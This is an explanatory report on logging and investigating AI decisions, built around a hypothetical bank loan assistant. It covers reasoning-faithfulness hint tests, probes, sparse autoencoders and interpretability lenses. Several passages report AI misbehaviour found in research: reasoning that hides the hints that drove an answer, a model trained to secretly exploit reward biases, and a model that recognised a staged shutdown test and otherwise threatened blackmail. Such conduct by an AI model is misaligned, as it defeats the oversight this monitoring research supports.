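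In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, even though the hospitals had reporting systems. Staff left events out most often because they hadn't considered them reportable. A wider duty to report might not raise that share unless it came with a clear list of what to report.

The volume of reports also matters. Suppose the clerks at the bank correct 2% of drafts before confirming them, and each correction counts as a near miss. That makes eight reports a day, or about 2,000 a year. With 500 similar companies, the supervisor would receive a million a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 100 full-time employees. Software could sort the reports first, but a warning about a changed unit in one of them would be easy to overlook.

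The Code of Practice offers a compromise for general-purpose models. Signatories must report each serious incident by a deadline, and Hennis points out that they must also consider near misses when they identify risks and reassess their safety frameworks. According to act legal's list, a serious incident report should include related patterns from monitoring, such as aggregate near-miss figures. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts this will hold in practice.

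A similar arrangement would suit deployers like the bank. The duty to report within days could stay limited to serious harm, with a clearer threshold for infringements of fundamental rights. Companies could report near misses to a separate body that cannot impose fines and would publish warnings without naming them. Each company could also send its supervisor a quarterly count by type. An entry such as "Unit changed without notice: 3" is quick to read, and if five banks sent the same one, someone would probably contact the file service.

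## Recording the model's written reasoning

The bank's final report left open only the question of why the model weighed the income as it did in each draft. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so an engineer could add a "reason" field to the log, copy that text into it and treat it as the answer. The supervisor and the refused applicants could then read it.

Logging software encourages readers to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its internal process. AgentTrace has log fields for an agent's "thought", "plan" and "reflection", and AlSayyad and colleagues describe its records as faithful to the agent's internal and external behaviour. The package can copy the text accurately, but it cannot check whether the text matches what happened inside the model.

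### Three kinds of text

For the refusal of application 8841, three different texts could end up in the "reason" field:

- The chain of thought, which the model writes before the draft. This text can influence the draft, because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for its next word.
- A summary of the chain of thought, supplied by the vendor. The model that produced the draft may not have written any of it.
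- An explanation that the bank requests afterwards. By then the refusal is part of the model's input, and the model can produce a plausible justification for it whatever led to it.

The third kind is easy to collect by accident. If the draft's schema puts "decision" before "reason", the model writes the refusal first, and the reason is an explanation written afterward, even though both arrive in the same reply.

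### What vendors return

A bank that uses a closed model may be unable to log the original chain of thought. The table draws on two developer guides, Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. For models that anyone can download and run, it uses OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* and a March survey in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

| Model | Original text | Summary |
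|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | Only as an encrypted copy | Yes, but the newest models omit it by default |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Only as an encrypted copy, on request | Yes, on request |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Yes | Not needed |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral | Yes | Not needed |

*When the Chain Breaks* lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning to developers, but Anthropic says that no setting returns the raw text and that developers receive a summary written by a different model. A bank that relied on the survey would label these summaries as original text.

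The bank can store the encrypted copy but can't read it, so its contract should require the vendor to decrypt the copy for an investigation. Some vendors may agree to provide more than their standard interface does. AWS's *Extended thinking*, for example, tells customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team.

Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is a poor way around the restriction, because Anthropic warns that several of its newest models may refuse such requests. It is safer to ask for the facts in the file that support the recommendation, since a clerk can check those facts.

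An empty field needs a status here too. The bank's settings may have hidden the summary, the model may have answered a simple request without any reasoning, or the vendor may have withheld the text for safety reasons. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from staff confirms that the older o3 models also sometimes left out the summary, particularly when a request included tools, which the loan assistant always uses. The bank should also log the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI's interface reports. If the count is 1,024 and the field is empty, the model produced reasoning that the bank didn't receive.

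### Testing whether the text is faithful

A reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. Nobody can establish this just by reading it, because an invented reason can sound as convincing as a true one. Researchers therefore plant an influence they know about and check whether the text admits it. *CRoS* (2026) describes one way to do this:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
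2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a supposed answer key.
3. Count the answers that change to the hinted one.
4. Among these, count the reasoning texts that acknowledge the hint's influence.

If 50 of 200 answers change and 20 of those 50 texts mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 40%. The rate excludes the 150 unchanged answers because there is no sign that the hint affected them. The test is better at exposing unfaithful texts than at confirming faithful ones, because a text that mentions the hint may still omit other influences.

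*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so no single figure describes reasoning models in general. Small differences between models mean little, because the rate also depends on who or what judges the texts. In related work, Young had three automated methods classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

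Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a bank that logs only the reasons given in the draft would miss most of these acknowledgements.

In most such tests the hint is in the user's message, whereas the loan assistant received the wrong income from a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on 15 open-weight models. Each model received information about a user's preferences, such as the user being politically conservative, either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. Among answers that followed the preference,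 the study counted how often the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less frequent when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

This is the closest evidence for the loan case, though not a perfect match. The assistant is supposed to use income, so it may mention income in its reasoning more readily than it would a user's politics.

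Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, but this didn't reliably help. The gap, now measured as the share of all answers that followed the preference without saying so, narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because reporting got worse for information in the user's message.

### Why the text can still be useful

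Some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing down intermediate steps. On these tasks, the model uses its chain of thought as working memory, so it can less easily leave out a step that the answer depends on.

The best recent evidence comes from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, generally on 60 science questions that each model could answer correctly. A simple hint gave the wrong answer outright, while a complex hint required a calculation to find it, such as "(X + D) mod 4". With the letters numbered from A = 0, X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

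With the simple hint, every model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. This fits the working-memory explanation, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could also occur because models are less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it. They don't specify whether they read the closed models' original reasoning or summaries of it.

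Models differ in what they have to write down. In another of their experiments, on multiplying large numbers, written reasoning improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. The loan assistant would probably write out steps when reconciling a year of payslips. But the step that mattered, treating 3,000 as a low income, takes no calculation, so the working-memory argument gives the bank little assurance that the assistant would write it down.

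Training can also change how the text relates to behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model failed to acknowledge 43% of the hints it followed, after correcting for chance. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the figure rose to 57%, and the model tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning made no significant difference. The study covered only one model family and 100 questions, so other models may develop differently.

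In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The bank therefore can't assume that a faithfulness result for one model version holds for the next, so its acceptance tests should include a hint test. It could take 200 applications that the assistant recommends approving and add a line to each file saying that another lender refused the applicant. If 40 recommendations change to refusal and the written reasoning mentions the other lender in 26 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 65%. The added line arrives through the file service, as real data would.

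### The field in the log

The rule for the schema is to label the text as the model's statement, record its type and origin, and never store it as the established cause. For span F, the model call that produced the draft for application 8841, the entry might include:

```json
{
  "span_id": "F",
  "bank.statement.text": "The applicant's income of 3,000 euros is low for the loan requested, and the score is weak. Refusal is recommended.",
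  "bank.statement.kind": "vendor summary",
  "bank.statement.describes": "reasoning of model m-0214",
  "bank.statement.written_by": "vendor's summary model, version not stated",
  "bank.statement.status": "received",
  "bank.statement.reasoning_tokens": 412,
  "bank.statement.original": "encrypted, store/5b93"
}
```

The text appears here in full for readability, but the bank would keep it in the restricted store. The "kind" field must be one of "chain of thought", "vendor summary", "later explanation" or "none". For a later explanation, the entry should also include the time and the bank's question, because a question such as "Why was the income too low?" suggests its own answer.

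The cause belongs in the incident report, along with the method used to establish it, such as the re-runs with corrected incomes. The log entry has no field for the cause.

Nothing in the statement looks wrong. It would read the same whether the applicant really earned 3,000 euros a year, the figure was monthly, or the weak score alone had led to the refusal. Even a statement that faithfully described the model's reasoning could mislead the bank. The model may have recommended refusal because it treated the income as low, but the income looked low only because the file service had changed the unit. If the bank had stored "low income" as the cause, its records would show a plausible reason for each of the 180 wrongful refusals, and an auditor who counted refusals by cause would have found nothing odd.

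The statement is more useful as a clue. Writing "3,000 euros" without "a month" or "a year" suggests that the model assumed a unit. An engineer can test this by adding the unit and running the application again. The bank can also count phrases across many statements. If "low income" appeared in 15% of statements in February and 70% on 1 March, someone should check that day's incomes, whether or not any single statement is faithful.

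### The comparison with human witnesses

One could object that this rule is too strict, since courts and accident investigators listen to people even though people also misremember and rationalise their decisions. For example, the clerk who confirmed the refusal might sincerely say that she checked the income when she only glanced at it.

That is a good argument for keeping the model's statement, which the rule requires. The clerk's account should be recorded the same way, with her name, the date and the question she was answering. An investigator would compare her account with the display times and the figures on the screen before accepting it, and wouldn't enter "income checked" as a fact just because she said so.

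Agreement among the model's 180 statements about the wrongful refusals is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 180 independent clerks would be. The statements all come from one model, so a single habit of wording or blind spot could explain why they agree. If they are summaries, a second model has also rephrased every one of them.

The bank can, however, check the model's statement by re-running the model, which it can't do with a clerk. If the model, given the correct income and the original score, still recommends refusal in most re-runs and now cites the size of the loan, then "low income" was at best part of the explanation.

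## Recording internal states that were learned, not designed

Re-runs test a model from the outside. Investigators would often rather look inside the system to see how it had classified something, as they could after one fatal crash.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's log to list how the software had classified her:

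| Seconds before impact | Recorded label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes with the label |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
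| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label "pedestrian" never appears in the list. The list also shows why the predicted paths were so poor. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a stationary object that had just appeared. When it registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to delay braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

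As in the loan case, no component reported a failure. Engineers could see from the labels what to repair, and Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The labels don't explain the whole crash, because the safety operator had been looking down for about five seconds, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

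Investigators could read the labels because engineers had built perception and path prediction as separate parts. The label that passed between them was a field with four permitted values (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other), each of which affected the predicted path in a defined way.

A driving system trained end to end has no field for how it classified an object. In 2016 NVIDIA described a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, and nobody had trained it to detect the outline of a road. If a car with that network hit someone, its log could contain every image and steering angle but no entry classifying the person. Engineers can train such a network to output object labels as well, but then someone has to establish that the steering depends on those labels.

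### Why an activation has no definition

The loan assistant's model is like the end-to-end network. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. For example, unit 5,113 in layer 40 might have the value −0.37. The bank could register the value's type, its position and the model version, which covers the representation half of a data element. The concept half is missing because nobody decided what unit 5,113 should measure.

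Nor can an engineer simply work out the meaning of each unit and write it down afterwards. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across many units. Two units are enough to show how this could work for three concepts:

- monthly pay: (1, 0)
- student: (−0.5, 0.87)
- self-employed: (−0.5, −0.87)

If several concepts are present, the model adds their patterns. The test for a concept is to multiply each activation by the corresponding number in the concept's pattern and add the results. A positive total means the concept is present. For a student on a yearly salary, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), so the total is 1 for "student" and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. The test works for any one or two concepts, but if all three are present, their patterns add up to (0, 0), the same activations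 as when none are present. The first unit is used in all three patterns, so it has no meaning of its own, and "student" is spread over both units.

Retraining can change the patterns too. Swapping two units along with all their connections would leave the model's text exactly the same, so training does not favor one location for a concept over another. A dictionary of units for model m-0214 could be wrong for its successor even if both handled every application identically.

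Storing everything in the hope of interpreting it later is expensive. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, 8,192 values per layer and 2 bytes per value, and suppose that each run of the assistant processes 20,000 tokens:

- One token: 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 MB
- One run: 1.3 MB × 20,000 = 26 GB
- One day: 26 GB × 400 runs = 10.5 TB

That is about 88,000 times the size of the bank's ordinary daily log, and not one of the values would have a definition.

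It would be cheaper to keep the text and the model and recompute the activations when someone needs them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) provides some evidence that this would work. On three small open models, changing the batch size or numerical precision altered the activations slightly but had little effect on classifiers that read them, as long as the text was the same. But the text could change if the model generated it again. At one common precision, changing the batch size led to a different token at the twentieth position in 25% of cases. The bank should therefore have the recorded text fed back into the model rather than have the model generate it again. The bank also needs the vendor's help before the vendor withdraws the model, because only the vendor has the activations.

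### Reading one property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes were first used to study what information a model's layers contain and later became live safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier and with less compute than text classifiers. The simplest kind, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes as the best studied, is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token.

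Suppose the bank wants to know whether the model treated an income as yearly. With the vendor's help, it could build a probe like this:

1. Prepare 2,000 files, half with "euros per year" after the income and half with "euros per month". Both halves must contain the same figures, or the probe may learn to distinguish large numbers from small ones.
2. Run the model on each file and save the activations at, say, layer 40 and the last token of the record.
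3. Fit a weight for each of the 8,192 activations, and a constant, so that the score comes out near 1 for yearly files and near 0 for monthly ones. The score is 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum of the activations plus the constant. If z is 2.3, the score is 0.91.
4. Choose a threshold, such as 0.8, above which a reading counts as "yearly".
5. Measure the error rates on files that played no part in the earlier steps.

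Accuracy depends heavily on the property being identified. Khatri's probes were right on 91 to 99% of messages when identifying spam, but on only 74 to 87% of film reviews when identifying whether the review was favourable. For readings taken while the model was processing its input, changing the batch size or precision altered only 0.076% of the verdicts, or about one application every three working days at the bank's volume. Where the generated text had diverged, 12.9% of the verdicts changed. Average accuracy concealed much of this because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the changes still affect individual applicants.

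*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that compressing a model's numbers mostly left existing probes intact, while fine-tuning (further training on new examples) frequently made them unreliable. The information was usually still in the activations, but its pattern had shifted from the one the probe was reading. This drift produces no warning, so the bank has to retest its probes after every model version change.

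Even an accurate probe can mislead an investigator. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, caution that a probe may pick up information that the model contains but doesn't use. To find out whether the draft depended on a "yearly" pattern, an investigator has to change the pattern and see whether the recommendation changes. *Telling FIBS* includes another sensible comparison, which is to ask the model a yes-or-no question and record how strongly it favours one answer. If that works as well as the probe, the bank doesn't need to build one.

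### Finding concepts nobody asked for

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to discover a model's concepts without a list:

1. Save the activations for a very large amount of ordinary text.
2. Train a second network to convert each set of activations into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list.
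3. Treat each entry in the long list as a candidate concept, or "feature".
4. Collect the texts on which a feature is strongest, and have a person or another model write a label for it.
5. Strengthen or suppress the feature and check whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

In 2024 Anthropic used the method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers strengthened that feature, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. But about 65% of the features in the largest set never became active, and the rebuilt activations lose information. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

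In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than an ordinary linear probe in a practical test, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of data it had not been trained on. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test covered only one task and one generation of autoencoders, and the researchers could name the property they were looking for in advance, which favours a probe.

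Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since developed another way to read activations without choosing a concept first. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the chance of each word appearing in the model's output, at that point or later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts. When applied to new activations, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them.

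Interventions suggest that the patterns behind the words in the readout affect the model's answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a question asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens also revealed signs of a hidden goal in a model that other researchers had trained to secretly exploit biases in how its answers were scored. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions, and they never appeared in a comparison model without that goal.

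Anthropic stresses that nobody designed these patterns and that they emerged during training. Gurnee and colleagues report that the patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations and that much of the model's routine work bypasses them. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns, the model named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish. The model's assumption that an income with no stated period is yearly could be just as automatic, in which case the lens would not show it.

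The readout is also an unordered list of words. If it contained "income", "loan" and "month" for application 8841, an investigator couldn't tell whether "month" referred to the income or the repayments. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

### Two analysts, one model

An analyst may claim to have found the part of the model, called a circuit, that produces a certain behaviour. For a supervisor to rely on this claim, a second competent analyst should reach the same conclusion.

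In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this with a simple task on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Anna and Tom went to the bank, and Tom handed the form to", the model should continue with "Anna". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. Mahale then used fixed rules to translate each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the AI Act, such as "early layers, distributed over many components".

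Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. A supervisor who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model's behaviour.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statements. With the scoring method fixed, the disagreement rate fell to 59.4%. It fell to 27.1% when Mahale removed the circuit's size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size. Circuits of equal size also agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, so the analyses were finding something. But 27.1% is a high rate of disagreement between two experts about where in the model something happens.

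This is a single-author study of one task on a model far smaller than the bank's, and nobody knows how the figure changes with scale. Better agreement wouldn't be enough either, because evidence could be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing, as Mahale notes in the paper on causal re-runs.

### Logging a reading as a measurement

Since a reading can be wrong in all these ways, the bank should log it as it would a reading from any other instrument, with the details that someone needs to judge it. For application 8841, the entry from the probe for yearly incomes might be:

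```json
{
  "span_id": "F",
  "bank.reading.instrument": "unit probe 3, layer 40, last token of the record",
  "bank.reading.measures": "similarity to files that state a yearly income",
  "bank.reading.score": 0.91,
  "bank.reading.threshold": 0.80,
  "bank.reading.model": "m-0214",
  "bank.reading.validation_set": "1,000 yearly and 1,000 monthly files, unit always stated",
  "bank.reading.detection_rate": 0.95,
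  "bank.reading.false_alarm_rate": 0.02,
  "bank.reading.inside_validated_range": false,
  "bank.reading.serving": "16-bit, batch size not stated"
}
```

The bank has established only that these activations resemble those from files with a stated yearly income, so the "measures" field does not contain the wording "the model believed the income was yearly". The "serving" field records the computing configuration because Khatri advises reporting it with the result.

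The most important field is "inside_validated_range". Every file in the validation set stated a unit, and the file for application 8841 didn't, so the error rates may not apply to it. To validate the probe on files without a unit, the bank would need to know how the model treated each one. It could find out by re-running each file with a unit added, but doing that for application 8841 would answer the investigator's question without a probe.

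A probe is more useful when the bank wants to screen every application. Suppose it has a second one that detects hidden instructions in an applicant's documents, also with 95% detection and 2% false alarms, and that one file in 1,000 contains such an instruction. Over 100,000 applications, about a year's work:

- 100 files contain an instruction, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 files don't, and the probe flags 1,998 of them.
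- Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are right, which is about 4.5%.

If the log recorded each alarm as "hidden instruction: yes", the entry would be false more than 95% of the time, and the bank would be accusing honest applicants of fraud. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. The probe can still be useful, because a clerk could read the roughly eight flagged files a day but not all 400. The log should record the alarm as a probe reading and the clerk's finding as a separate entry.

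Neither probe would have warned the bank on 1 March. The probe for yearly incomes measures the model's state, not the applicant's pay. If the model treated 3,000 as a yearly figure, "yearly" was the correct reading, and it would have looked the same as the readings from February.

### Ways around the missing definitions

Engineers could design part of the model so that its states have defined meanings. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network predicts a list of human-defined concepts, and a second network makes the decision from that list alone. For photographs of birds, the concepts included wing colour and beak shape. A person can read the list, correct a wrong entry and see whether the decision changes.

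The bottleneck raised the error rate on the bird photographs from about 17% to between 20% and 24%, depending on the training method. It did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, where the concepts were the signs a radiologist looks for. This is a reason to use bottlenecks in fields where experts already know which facts should count, such as lending. The bank could have the language model extract income, unit, debts and employment into defined fields, and let an ordinary scoring rule decide from those fields. A refused applicant could then learn exactly which figures led to the refusal. The decision would leave out any information that doesn't fit a field, such as an employer's letter explaining three months without pay.

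The labels in Tempe were also a bottleneck, and they show another way a bottleneck can fail. The software had to classify a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and each time it changed the label, it discarded what it had already recorded about her movement. A network without labels might have represented her better, but nobody could have read that representation from its log.

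Better interpretability would avoid this trade-off, since it leaves the model as it is. The best argument for it is that behaviour can be misleading. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Testers who looked only at its original output would have found no problem. Anthropic also used the lens when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A suspicious word in a readout is a reason to investigate, but an empty readout rules out very little.

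The remaining option is to specify only behaviour, as the bank does for its clerks. The bank can require a clerk to convert a monthly figure or ask without knowing how her brain represents "monthly". A behavioural requirement applies equally to the vendor's next model. Two testers who run the same 50 applications and compare the figures should also get nearly the same count, unlike Mahale's analysts. The requirement also addresses the harm to the applicant, which was a wrong decision, regardless of which activations produced it.

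The blackmail test is the main evidence against relying on behaviour alone, because a model that answers differently when its input looks like a test can pass every test. This is a serious problem for an agent with wide powers, because testers have to stage the dangerous situations. The loan assistant is easier to test fairly. The bank can mix altered copies of real files into the day's applications, as it would with the clerks' test drafts, and the model would have little to tell them apart by.
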